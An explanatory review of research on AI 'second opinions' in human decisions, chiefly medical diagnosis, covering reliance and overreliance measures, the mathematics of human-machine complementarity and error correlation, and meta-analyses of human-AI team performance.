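# Machine second opinions in high-stakes human decisions

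## What a machine second opinion is and how its effect is counted

A machine second opinion is an automated recommendation on a case that a person also judges, where the machine does not decide alone. Doctors receive these recommendations on scans and diagnoses, judges on defendants, and social workers on reports of child abuse. Pilots, border officers and referees receive them too. Research compares how often people err, and how badly, with the recommendation and without it. Most of the evidence comes from medicine. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) quotes S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State, who says that a second opinion once meant "go to another doctor" and that a physician can now consult a program in the same session. In 2025 about 20 percent of clinicians were doing so with a language model (a program that generates text, like the one behind ChatGPT), according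 to an Elsevier study cited in Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*.

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a case from a diagnostic exercise in Lahore, Pakistan. A 55-year-old woman has trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, and weakness that gets worse during the day. Her blood contains antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts the signal from nerve to muscle. A physician could probably make the diagnosis from these findings. But the program on the screen gave amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and cited an electromyogram, a recording of electrical activity in the muscles, that the physicians had not been given. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, who ran the exercise, had planted the error to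 see how physicians would respond.

To measure how a program affected a physician's judgement, we need to know what she thought before she saw its output, what the program showed, what she finally wrote down, and what the patient actually had. Much of the disagreement in this literature comes from studies that lack the physician's initial judgement.

Some related uses of software are not machine second opinions. Under full automation, no person judges the case, so the machine's answer is the only one. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that research on human-AI teams, in which the person stays accountable for the decision, excludes such cases. A laboratory analyser that prints a potassium level doesn't give an opinion either, because it supplies evidence but no answer. The boundary is not sharp, because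 some programs help a doctor test her own hypothesis without displaying a prediction.

Triage is different again, because the software decides which cases a person sees. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk in which Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School proposed a version of this. The AI would read the scans on which it is confident and clinicians would read the rest, so the AI's scans would get only one opinion. Clinicians would also see the AI's answer whenever they are unsure about a scan assigned to them, so one hospital could use both triage and second opinions.

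### Who sees what, and when

In sequential presentation, which radiologists call "second reader" use, the person records a judgement first, then sees the machine's and may revise their own. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool that works roughly this way, AI Consult, in live use at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. The clinician types a diagnosis or prescription into the patient's record. When she moves to the next field, the software sends the record to a language model, which returns a colour. Green means no concern, and yellow is a notice she can open or ignore. Red is a pop-up she must acknowledge before she continues, but the decision is still hers. In one visit, a red alert led a clinician to remove an antibiotic that the patient did not need.

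In concurrent presentation, the person sees the case and the machine's recommendation together. For example, a radiologist opens a chest scan that already shows the program's marks. This arrangement is appealing because it can save time. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, cites several studies in which radiologists read faster this way than with the machine as second reader, but performed slightly worse (often on only one task). The concern is anchoring, in which an answer seen early draws a later judgement towards it.

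In independent reading, the human and the machine each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. This is based on a practice older than AI. Breast screening programmes typically have two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a case on which they differ goes to arbitration, a further judgement by a person or panel. With a machine second opinion, the machine replaces one of the two readers. A case on which human and machine give different answers is called a discordant case.

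The separation between the two opinions is easy to lose. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, five radiologists and an AI model did the first reading, and the second readers saw the first reader's annotations. The researchers chose this design to study how second readers behave, but it meant that the second reading was not independent. The human's opinion can also influence the machine's. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had physicians paste their own answers into a language model along with the case, and instructed the model to analyse the case before considering those answers. The transcripts suggested that the model's analysis drew on them anyway.

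Error correlation is the degree to which the human and the machine are wrong on the same cases. It limits how much a second opinion can add, even when a clinic keeps their answers separate, because two readers who never see each other's work can still miss the same tumours.

### The table of outcomes

Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer and somebody later learns the truth. There are eight possible outcomes, because the person's first judgement is right or wrong, the machine is right or wrong, and the person then keeps or changes their answer.

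| First judgement | Machine | The person | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Stays | Right | Justified refusal |
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Right | Useful correction |
| Wrong | Right | Stays | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Right | Stays | Right | Shared right answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Stays | Wrong | Shared error |
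| Right | Right | Switches | Wrong | Right answer abandoned against all advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Switches | Right | Right answer found against all advice |

A physician in Lahore who changed a diagnosis from myasthenia gravis to ALS belongs in the top row. In general, overreliance means accepting the machine's recommendation when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting or discounting it when it is right. Both terms describe behaviour, which can have several causes. Automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over contrary evidence, is one cause of overreliance, but a doctor without this bias may still follow a bad recommendation when tired or poorly informed.

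*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines a two-part measure using the four rows in which the person and the machine initially disagree. The first part is the share of cases in which the person switched, counting only those where the person was wrong and the machine right. The second is the share in which the person stayed, counting only those where the person was right and the machine wrong. If a doctor starts out wrong on 20 cases that the machine gets right, and switches on 12 of them, her first score is 0.6. If she starts out right on 10 cases that the machine gets wrong, and stays on 9, her second score is 0.9. She rarely accepts a bad recommendation, but she rejects 8 of the 20 useful ones. A single figure for how often she follows the machine would not separate these two results.

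Not all studies use the labels in the table. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three naming schemes. Under the oldest, a shared error counts as overreliance even though the person would have made the same mistake alone. Another calls useful corrections "beneficial over-reliance". Two papers can therefore report quite different rates of overreliance for the same behaviour, so readers have to check which rows of the table each paper counted.

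### Why agreement proves little

If a doctor and a program both answer "cancer" and the doctor's final answer is "cancer", did she rely on the program? Nobody can tell. She would have written the same word with the screen switched off. Schemmer and colleagues leave the four agreement rows out of their measure for this reason. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, put the restriction into the definition itself, where reliance is the probability that the person chooses the machine's answer given that it differs from her own:

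reliance = Pr(final = machine | machine ≠ first)

The quantity is undefined when the two answers match, but people can still easily mistake high agreement for influence. *Under what influence*, by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, examined four diagnostic studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Agreement between clinicians and AI was as high as 81 percent, while the AI's effect on decision quality varied widely between studies.

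A matching recommendation can still do harm. A doctor who is wrong may skip an extra test she was about to order after seeing a program give the same wrong answer. Campagner and colleagues list automation complacency beside the shared-error row, but the table can't separate that doctor from one who would have skipped the test anyway.

In a concurrent design, the doctor sees the recommendation before she commits to an answer, so her unaided judgement is not recorded for any case. If her final answer matches a wrong recommendation, the cause could be overreliance, or she could have made the same mistake unaided. Researchers can partly solve this by having the same doctors read the same cases unaided in another session. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance in Detecting Thoracic Pathologies on CT and Chest X-ray* covers 38 studies, of which 19 used a concurrent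 design with such an unaided reading for comparison and 20 used a sequential one (at least one must have used both). A separate session gives a fair estimate of the average effect but weaker evidence about any single case, because a radiologist can read the same scan differently a month later.

Unsurprisingly, 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used a sequential design, in which people give their own answer before they see the machine's. But a doctor who has to write down an answer first may not behave like a radiologist who starts with the machine's marks already on the screen.

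Guo and colleagues raise a deeper objection to the whole table, because it classifies people's decisions by their outcomes. Suppose a machine is right 95 times in 100 on some kind of case and a doctor 70 times. When they disagree and she has nothing else to go on, she should follow the machine, though she will sometimes copy a mistake. In the table, that counts as overreliance. Guo and colleagues would say that she over-relies only if she follows the machine more often than a fully rational person with the same information would. They also separate two ways of losing accuracy: following the machine too often or too seldom, and following it about the right number of times but on the wrong cases. Better information about the machine's overall accuracy might fix the first problem but do little for the second. In practice most experiments count by outcome, which is much easier, but such a count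 can't by itself show that anyone used poor judgement.

### When the answer is a number

A sentence in months, a price or a probability of relapse leaves room to move part of the way. Researchers measure the movement with the weight of advice, the share of the distance from one's first estimate to the advice that one moves:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If someone first estimates 40, receives advice of 80 and settles on 50, she has moved 10 of a possible 40, so the weight of the advice is 0.25. Ignoring the advice gives 0, adopting it gives 1, and splitting the difference gives 0.5. If she had moved down to 30, the weight would have been −0.25. Some papers, including one by Campagner and colleagues, use absolute values in the formula, which gives a move away from the advice the same weight as an equal move towards it. When the advice equals the first estimate, the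 formula divides by zero, so it can't measure the effect of advice that agrees with her.

The weight also doesn't measure whether moving was wise. If the true value was 45, our estimator started 5 away and ended 5 away on the other side, and a weight of 1 would have made the error much larger.

### Better than whom?

Augmentation means that the person with the machine does better than the person alone. Complementarity, which many papers call synergy, asks for more: the person with the machine must do better than either alone. Ferrario and colleagues write it in terms of error:

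error of the pair < min(error of the person, error of the machine)

The trial by Everett and colleagues shows the difference between augmentation and complementarity. Physicians averaged 75 percent on written cases with conventional resources, and 82 percent after they saw a language model's second opinion and revised their answers. The model alone averaged 87 percent on a sample of 30 responses. So there was augmentation but no sign of complementarity, although the difference between physicians with the model and the model alone was not statistically significant. Complementarity is also a relative standard. Ferrario and colleagues note that a poor doctor and a poor program can meet it if they do better together than either does alone, even if their joint performance is still poor.

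"Better" usually means more accurate, and accuracy combines sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a reader correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the reader correctly clears.

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, give figures for mammography: 80 percent sensitivity, 90 percent specificity, and cancer in 1 percent of the women screened. Among 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and the reader flags 8 of them. She also flags 99 of the 990 who don't, so only about 7 percent of the women she flags have cancer. Her accuracy is about 90 percent. A reader who cleared everybody without looking would score 99 percent and find no cancers at all.

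A machine second opinion can also correct some mistakes and cause others, and the change in average accuracy doesn't show how many of each. If a doctor's accuracy on 100 cases rises from 80 to 85, she may have corrected five mistakes and made no new ones, or she may have corrected fifteen and made ten new ones on patients she would have diagnosed correctly by herself. Everett and colleagues published enough detail to separate the gains from the losses. On the part of the score that covers the final diagnosis and the next steps, physicians improved in 52 cases after the second opinion, got worse in 12 and stayed the same in 83 (the counts add up to 147, one more than the 146 cases in the analysis). In eleven of the twelve cases that got worse, the loss was a single point. The rubric wasn't designed to measure how much those points would matter to a patient.

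New errors may also be unevenly distributed. Rajpurkar warned the transplant symposium that giving AI to every physician could help some and harm others, and Ferrario and colleagues make a similar point about subgroups in the data. A clinic's overall accuracy can rise while its results get worse for one group of patients, if that group is small enough.

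## When two opinions can beat the better one

Suppose a doctor and a program both judge whether a scan shows a fracture. The doctor is right on 80 percent of scans and the program on 90 percent. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the doctor is equally likely to be wrong whether the program is right or wrong. Multiplying the rates gives the frequency of each of the four combinations of right and wrong answers.

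| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 72% | 8% |
| Doctor wrong | 18% | 2% |

If the doctor never changes an answer that the program shares, she gets the 72 percent right and the 2 percent wrong. That leaves the 26 percent of scans on which they disagree. The question has only two answers, so one of them must be right each time. Let q be the share of disagreements in which she ends up on the right side:

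accuracy of the pair = 72% + 26% × q

If she always keeps her own answer, she is right in 8 of every 26 disagreements and the pair scores 80 percent. If she tosses a coin to choose between the two answers, the pair scores 85 percent, which counts as augmentation even though it takes no skill. If she always defers to the program, she is right in 18 of every 26 and the pair scores 90 percent. So the pair beats the program only if q, the share of disagreements in which she picks the right answer, is above 18/26, or about 69 percent. If she always chose correctly, the pair would score 98 percent.

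We can also count from the program's answers. The pair gains a case each time the doctor correctly overrides the program and loses one each time she overrides it wrongly, so the pair beats the program exactly when more than half of her overrides are right. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove this in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* for any pair in which the machine is the more accurate member and agreed answers stand. If our doctor overrides the program on 10 scans in every 100 and is right on 6 of them, the pair reaches 92 percent. But she is right in only 31 percent of all disagreements, so she has to be selective about when she overrides the program.

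Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi then examined seven sets of clinical data in which clinicians answered first and saw an AI's answer afterwards. In three, the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI, and the two together were more accurate than either alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and fewer than half of the clinicians' overrides were right. The researchers call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The counts suggest a simpler explanation, which is that clinicians readily overrode the AI but too often chose the wrong cases. In a study of knee scans, radiologists disagreed with the AI 507 times. They kept their own answer 440 times and were right in 202 of those.

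### When both miss the same cases

It is optimistic to assume that the doctor and the program make mistakes independently. A blurred scan is hard for both, and a program trained on doctors' labels may repeat doctors' mistakes. With accuracies of 80 and 90 percent, both would be wrong on 2 percent of scans if their mistakes were independent, but if their mistakes were correlated, both could be wrong on, say, 8 percent.

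| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72% | 78% |
| Only the doctor right | 8% | 2% |
| Only the program right | 18% | 12% |
| Both wrong | 2% | 8% |
| Best the pair can do | 98% | 92% |
| q needed to beat the program | 69% | 86% |

The doctor and the program now agree on 86 percent of scans, up from 74, which is easy to mistake for a better partnership. She could correct the program on only two scans in every hundred, and she would have to find them among the 14 on which they disagree.

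A standard formula connects these figures to the error correlation, ρ. If the doctor's error rate is h and the program's is m, then

share both get wrong = h × m + ρ × √(h(1 − h) × m(1 − m))

If the doctor is wrong in 20 percent of cases and the program in 10 percent, the square root is 12 percent. Then ρ is 0 if their errors are independent and 0.5 if both are wrong in 8 percent of cases. It can't go above 0.67, because they can't both be wrong in more than the 10 percent of cases the program gets wrong. At that limit, the doctor is never right when the program is wrong, so no way of combining their answers can beat the program.

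Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, offer a cut-off for ρ. Above it, they argue, no rule that uses only the two answers and the two levels of confidence can beat the better member. A clinic cannot simply measure ρ and use this cut-off to decide whether a program is worth having, because a footnote restricts the formula to readers whose accuracy is near chance, which is about 50 percent on a yes-or-no question. For our doctor and program the formula gives 3.1, and no correlation can exceed 1. The paper also states a cut-off of 0.8 for two readers who are each 80 percent accurate, but the full formula gives 3.2.

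There is better evidence for the general idea that low correlation helps. Among 4,000 pairings of people with image-recognition programs, Guo, Wu and Yiu found an average gain of 4.2 percentage points when the correlation was below their cut-off and no clear gain when it was above. But the formula shouldn't be used to judge a program that is right nine times in ten. Whether two opinions beat the better one also depends on how well the doctor chooses between them when they disagree, except in the extreme case where she can never correct the program's mistakes.

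### What helps a person pick the right side

A person can most obviously improve on a program's judgment when she has information the program lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight. An observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg should overrule it. Similarly, a doctor may know that her patient stopped taking a drug last week, although the record still lists it. If the program relied on the record and the drug matters to the diagnosis, her chance of being right when she disagrees with the program is far above the usual 31 percent.

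The program may have information that she lacks, and she can't always tell such information from a mistake. To the physicians in Lahore, the electromyogram behind the planted error would have looked like information that only the program had.

Confidence also helps if it is higher on the cases a person gets right. Suppose two doctors, each right 80 percent of the time, each work with the program that is right 90 percent of the time. The first is 80 percent sure of every answer. She is well calibrated, meaning that her stated confidence matches how often she is right, but she can't use her confidence to decide when to override the program. The second is also well calibrated, but she is 99 percent sure on half of the scans and 61 percent sure on the rest. If the program is equally accurate on both halves and its errors are independent of hers within each, she can use her own answers on the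 first half and the program's on the second, and the pair will be right 94.5 percent of the time (the average of 99 and 90). Researchers call this ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones metacognitive sensitivity.

The calculation assumes that the second doctor knows how the program performs on the scans she is sure about. To learn this, she needs feedback, especially on cases where she and the program disagree. Ferrario and colleagues stress that complementarity can be measured only once the truth is known, so it can't guide the decision at hand. But a doctor who learns how her past disagreements turned out can at least form a view of where the program fails. This feedback may come late or not at all, and a radiologist who clears a scan may never hear about the tumour she missed.

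### Combining the answers by formula

A formula can choose instead. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) asked 145 people to sort pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and bicycle, and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. The researchers had distorted the pictures to make the task hard. Five image-recognition programs sorted the same pictures and gave a probability for every category. The people and programs all answered independently.

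The researchers then fitted a statistical model to pictures with known answers. It estimated how informative each source's confidence was, and how closely the human's and the machine's confidence rose and fell together. For a new picture, the model used these estimates to combine both sets of answers and find the most probable category. On the most distorted pictures, a simple version that used only the answers was right 63.6 percent of the time. Adding both kinds of confidence and a record of each source's typical mix-ups raised accuracy to 74.8 percent. Human confidence improved the result even when the machine's was already in the model, so asking people how sure they are is an easy way to improve a pair's accuracy.

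The correlation between a human and a machine was about 0.4, against about 0.7 between two humans and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. These correlations describe underlying confidence, so they can't go into the error formula above. This lower correlation is why a machine could be a better partner for a person than another human, even if the machine was less accurate than she was. But the advantage held only when the human and machine were about equally accurate. Steyvers and colleagues also used an unusual standard for complementarity, which required mixed pairs to beat a pair of humans and a pair of machines rather than a human and a machine working alone.

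In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to medical diagnosis, where there are thousands of possible answers. They used 2,133 written cases and 40,762 responses from physicians on the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform. Five language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, gave up to five ranked diagnoses for each case. Software matched different names for the same disease. Each diagnosis then earned points for its rank (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third), multiplied by a weight based on its source's accuracy on other cases.

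Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists pneumonia and then pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. A model with a weight of 1.2 lists embolism and then heart failure. Pneumonia gets 1 point and heart failure gets 0.6. Embolism wins with 1.7 points, 0.5 from the physician and 1.2 from the model.

One physician combined with one model did better than either alone, even though four of the five models beat the average physician. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the model, and an individual physician had named it in 30 to 38 percent of those cases. The models also often listed diagnoses that physicians had missed.

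Agreement is informative when there are many possible diagnoses. On a yes-or-no question, two readers who are both wrong must give the same wrong answer, but physicians and models who were both wrong about a written case seldom put the same wrong disease first. Points for wrong answers were therefore spread across different diseases while points for the right answer added up, so the points system could be used to identify the right answer without knowing who was reliable on that case.

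Zöller and colleagues think their gains are probably an upper bound for clinical practice, because the platform's editors choose cases partly for their teaching value and may leave out the common and straightforward ones. The models are also old now, and physicians would have less to add to a stronger one. The researchers also never showed the pooled diagnosis to a physician who then had to decide.

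Most experiments in which a person sees a machine's advice and then decides find no complementarity. Both of these studies found it when they combined the answers with a formula. Neither study also showed people the same answers as advice, so this comparison is across different tasks, but there are good reasons to expect the formula to do better. It combines independent answers, while a person who has seen the advice may be drawn towards it. Its weights come from hundreds of cases with known answers, and it applies them the same way every time. A doctor has to judge the program's reliability from the few disagreements she remembers, and she may give her own opinion extra weight because she knows the reasons for it. A hospital that wants a doctor to make the final decision would have to show her the pooled answer, and she could still reject it when it is right.

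### No free lunch

A formula also needs the right data. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) asked whether any rule could safely combine two opinions without a record of how they behave together. Their theorem covers yes-or-no questions where only accuracy counts. It assumes that each member of the pair gives calibrated probabilities, so that when a member gives patients a 70 percent chance of disease, 70 percent of them have it. It also assumes that a fixed rule turns the two probabilities into an answer without randomness, and that nobody knows how the two members' errors overlap.

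Under these conditions, any rule for combining the two opinions will do worse than both members in some possible setting, unless it essentially always follows the same member. This is true of averaging the probabilities and of following whoever is more confident.

In an invented example, a doctor and a program judge the same 30 cases. On ten of them, the doctor is 90 percent sure and the program is 60 percent sure. On another ten, it is the other way round. On the last ten, both are 60 percent sure and give the same answer.

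| | Doctor right | Program right | More confident member right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor more confident (10 cases) | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Program more confident (10 cases) | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Equally unsure (10 cases) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 21 | 21 | 20 |

Both are perfectly calibrated. The doctor, for instance, is right on 9 of the 10 cases where she is 90 percent sure and on 12 of the 20 where she is 60 percent sure. But following whichever of the two is more confident gives 20 right answers, one fewer than either gets alone. The example is contrived, and the theorem doesn't establish how common such settings are. It rules out a guarantee, but many rules may still work well in most clinics.

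Peng and colleagues allow one exception. A calibrated member is never wrong when it is completely certain, so the other can safely defer to it. Being 95 percent sure is not enough, because the 5 percent of cases it gets wrong might be exactly those on which the two disagree. This suggests letting one member decide and having the other intervene only for obvious errors. The red alerts at the Nairobi clinics come fairly close to this, although a language model is never certain in the strict sense.

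There are also two ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion by changing its assumptions. One is to ensure that errors are independent, which nobody can guarantee when a doctor and a program assess the same scan. The other, more practical way is to collect past cases that include both opinions and the correct answer, and use them to learn which opinion to follow and when. Steyvers and Zöller both did a version of this. A hospital could too, provided it records the doctor's answer before she sees the program's.

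### As the machine pulls ahead

Now keep the doctor at 80 percent with independent errors, and let the program improve.

| Program alone | Only the doctor right | Best the pair can do | q needed to beat the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16% | 96% | 50% |
| 90% | 8% | 98% | 69% |
| 95% | 4% | 99% | 83% |
| 99% | 0.8% | 99.8% | 96% |

The doctor and the 99 percent program disagree on about 206 scans in every thousand, and the doctor is right on 8 of them. She could still improve on the program's accuracy, but she would have to find those 8 without wrongly overriding it on 8 or more of the others. Even then, the gain might not be worth her time. Ferrario and colleagues criticise the usual definition of complementarity because it counts any improvement as a success, however small it is or however many resources it takes.

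Some machines are already far better than physicians at difficult diagnoses. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which asks for information about a simulated patient, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as the results arrive. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and 22 percent without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians scored 47 percent.

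The physicians were generalists working alone, so a team of specialists might have done much better. More importantly for second opinions, the study compared physicians with the system but did not test them together. The published scores don't show how often a physician was right when the system was wrong.

We can make a rough estimate for the hard cases by assuming that the physician's and the system's errors are independent. Only the physician would then be right in about 6 percent of cases (36 percent of the 17 percent that the system missed), and only the system in about 53 percent. If the pair always chose the right answer when either had it, they would be right in 89 percent of cases. But when just one of them was right, it would be the physician only about one time in ten. The 6 percent figure is probably too high, because cases that the system misses are likely to be difficult for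 a generalist too.

With a gap this large, a physician who accepted every answer would do far better than one who relied on her own judgement. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* raises the question of why a person should then take part at all, ethical and legal reasons aside. One answer is that a simulated case leaves out what a doctor might notice at the bedside, which is where her private information would come from. Another is that a score on selected cases may not hold for the patients of a particular hospital.

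Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that could help settle this. According to EconoTimes, patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. This study, too, will compare the two without testing how well they work together. But if the researchers publish both answers for each patient along with the final diagnosis, others could count the cases that only the physician got right.

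## What pooled experiments show

Many experiments score the person alone, the machine alone, and the person with the machine. A meta-analysis averages their results, which requires a common unit because one team may count correct diagnoses and another minutes. The usual unit is Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores between people), with a correction for small samples. If radiologists' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points.

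By convention, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. But a large effect may not matter much to patients. If radiologists are all about equally good, with a standard deviation of only 2 points, a gain of 1.6 points counts as large.

### Better than the person, worse than the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published the first large synthesis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, in 2024. They looked for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported all three scores, and found 106 in 74 papers. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, so together they yielded 370 effect sizes.

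On average, people with a machine did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the person or the machine alone by 0.23 (interval 0.07 to 0.39). The experiments therefore showed augmentation on average, but not complementarity. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points, the machine would add about 6 points to a person's accuracy, and the pair would still score about 2 points below whichever was better alone.

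The pairs usually performed better than one member and worse than the other. Vaccaro and colleagues also found the pairs 0.30 ahead of the machine alone, although the confidence interval just includes zero.

Who was stronger made a big difference.

| Stronger alone | Effect sizes | Augmentation | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Machine | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |

When the machine was stronger than the person, its help improved the person's performance more, but the two together still did worse than the machine alone. The overall figure of −0.23 depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose. The machine was stronger in two thirds of the comparisons, and if it had been stronger in only half, the average would have been close to zero.

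One team's experiments show the contrast well because both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and a machine with the same accuracy, 73 percent. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the machine's help. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone, hardly better than guessing, and 69 percent with the machine's help. If human and machine errors were independent, at least one of the two would have been right on about 95 percent of the birds and 88 percent of the reviews. By that estimate, people with the machine's help got most of the available gain on birds, but on reviews they scored below the machine alone despite having plenty of room to beat it.

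Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. That seems plausible, though a stronger machine leaves fewer errors for people to correct, as Campagner and colleagues found with clinicians.

The average effect also differed by type of task. It was −0.27 when people chose between options or gave a number, and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The second figure is based on only 34 effect sizes, and the true effect could easily be zero. The first is more relevant to machine second opinions, which are about decisions.

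In the supplement to the 2024 synthesis, complementarity averaged −0.53 for yes-or-no answers and −0.81 for numerical ones, but 0.11 (interval −0.17 to 0.39) when people chose among several categories. This fits the earlier point that agreement is more informative when there are many possible answers. But the kind of data might explain the difference just as well, since tasks with images averaged 0.07 and tasks with numerical data −1.08. The average was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts.

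### The same question for generative AI

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, such as programs that classify images or predict a number. In October 2026 the same team published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a synthesis of experiments on generative AI, which writes text or makes images. AI agents did nearly all of the work. They followed citations to 15,495 records, screened the abstracts, read the papers that passed and extracted the numbers. They will repeat this as new papers appear, so the averages will change.

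| | 2024 synthesis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes for augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
| Augmentation | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes for complementarity | 370 | 171 |
| Complementarity | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The two sets of papers show the same pattern, although they hardly overlap. In the 2024 synthesis, average complementarity rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023, which the researchers saw as a possible sign of progress. The update shows no sign that the rise continued, but it covers different tasks and machines.

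The update is larger, but it provides less evidence about complementarity than its size suggests, because papers could qualify without measuring the machine's performance alone, and most didn't measure it. The −0.35 comes from 54 experiments, which may be unusual. Eight of them had results far from what the statistical model predicted, and without those eight the figure shrinks to −0.20. The average is therefore probably negative, but its size is uncertain. For augmentation, smaller experiments showed larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The augmentation figure also combines improvements in speed, accuracy and creative quality, so it relates only loosely to second opinions.

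Vaccaro and colleagues found more augmentation and more complementarity in experiments where the person and the machine handled different parts of a task. They also found more augmentation in experiments where the machine explained its answers. In the 2024 analysis, neither feature had made a significant difference, but only four effect sizes had come from experiments that divided the task. In one of those earlier experiments, the machine made the decision with advice from people, the reverse of the usual second opinion. Physical therapists corrected the features that a program used to assess a patient, and the program then made the assessment. It was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the therapists alone and 87 percent for the program alone.

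These patterns are hypotheses for future experiments to test more than findings. The researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, so some differences will have arisen by chance. Features also tend to occur together. For example, experiments that divide the labour may also use different tasks or more skilled participants, and analysing one feature at a time can't show which of these helped.

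The automated extraction may also have introduced errors. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and had an AI model from a different company check another 30. The second model agreed with 90 percent of the screening decisions and 83 percent of the decisions after a full reading, and it found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. These results are encouraging, but models from different companies can make the same mistakes, and nobody outside the team has done a large check.

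### Did people have a chance to learn?

The main reply to these discouraging averages is that most experiments gave people no way to find out when the machine was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 synthesis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. In a typical experiment, participants judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and were not told the right answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 papers had any condition with this kind of outcome feedback.

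Berger and colleagues then estimated complementarity with and without it. The brackets give 95 percent credible intervals, the ranges that probably contain the true average.

| | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Only those where the machine explained its answers | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

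Explanations were associated with positive complementarity when people also got feedback, though the interval includes zero, and with clearly negative complementarity when they didn't. Berger and colleagues think that explanations help mainly when people can check them against what turned out to be true. For example, a radiologist who learns the correct diagnoses can notice that a program keeps mistaking the same harmless shadow for a fracture, and learn to ignore it in those cases. Without the diagnoses, she sees an explanation for every answer but not which answers were wrong.

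This is a good hypothesis, but the evidence for it is correlational. None of the 74 papers randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the table compares different experiments, with different tasks, people and machines. The positive figure of 0.30 is based on 24 effect sizes. Judging by the list of feedback studies in the preprint's supplement, these appear to come from just four papers, on tasks such as predicting whether an offender will reoffend, classifying beer reviews and answering questions from a law school entrance test. If people in those four papers were about as good as the machine, that could explain the better results without any learning. Berger and colleagues did add the features from the 2024 synthesis to their analysis, one at a time, and the association with feedback kept the same direction in all 12 versions, but with so few papers, such adjustments can't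 rule out many other explanations.

The analysis could also understate the benefit of feedback. Most papers report only an average over the whole session, which includes the early cases, before participants had a chance to learn. In three datasets that recorded every case, participants relied more on a better-performing machine over the session if they had informative signals to learn from.

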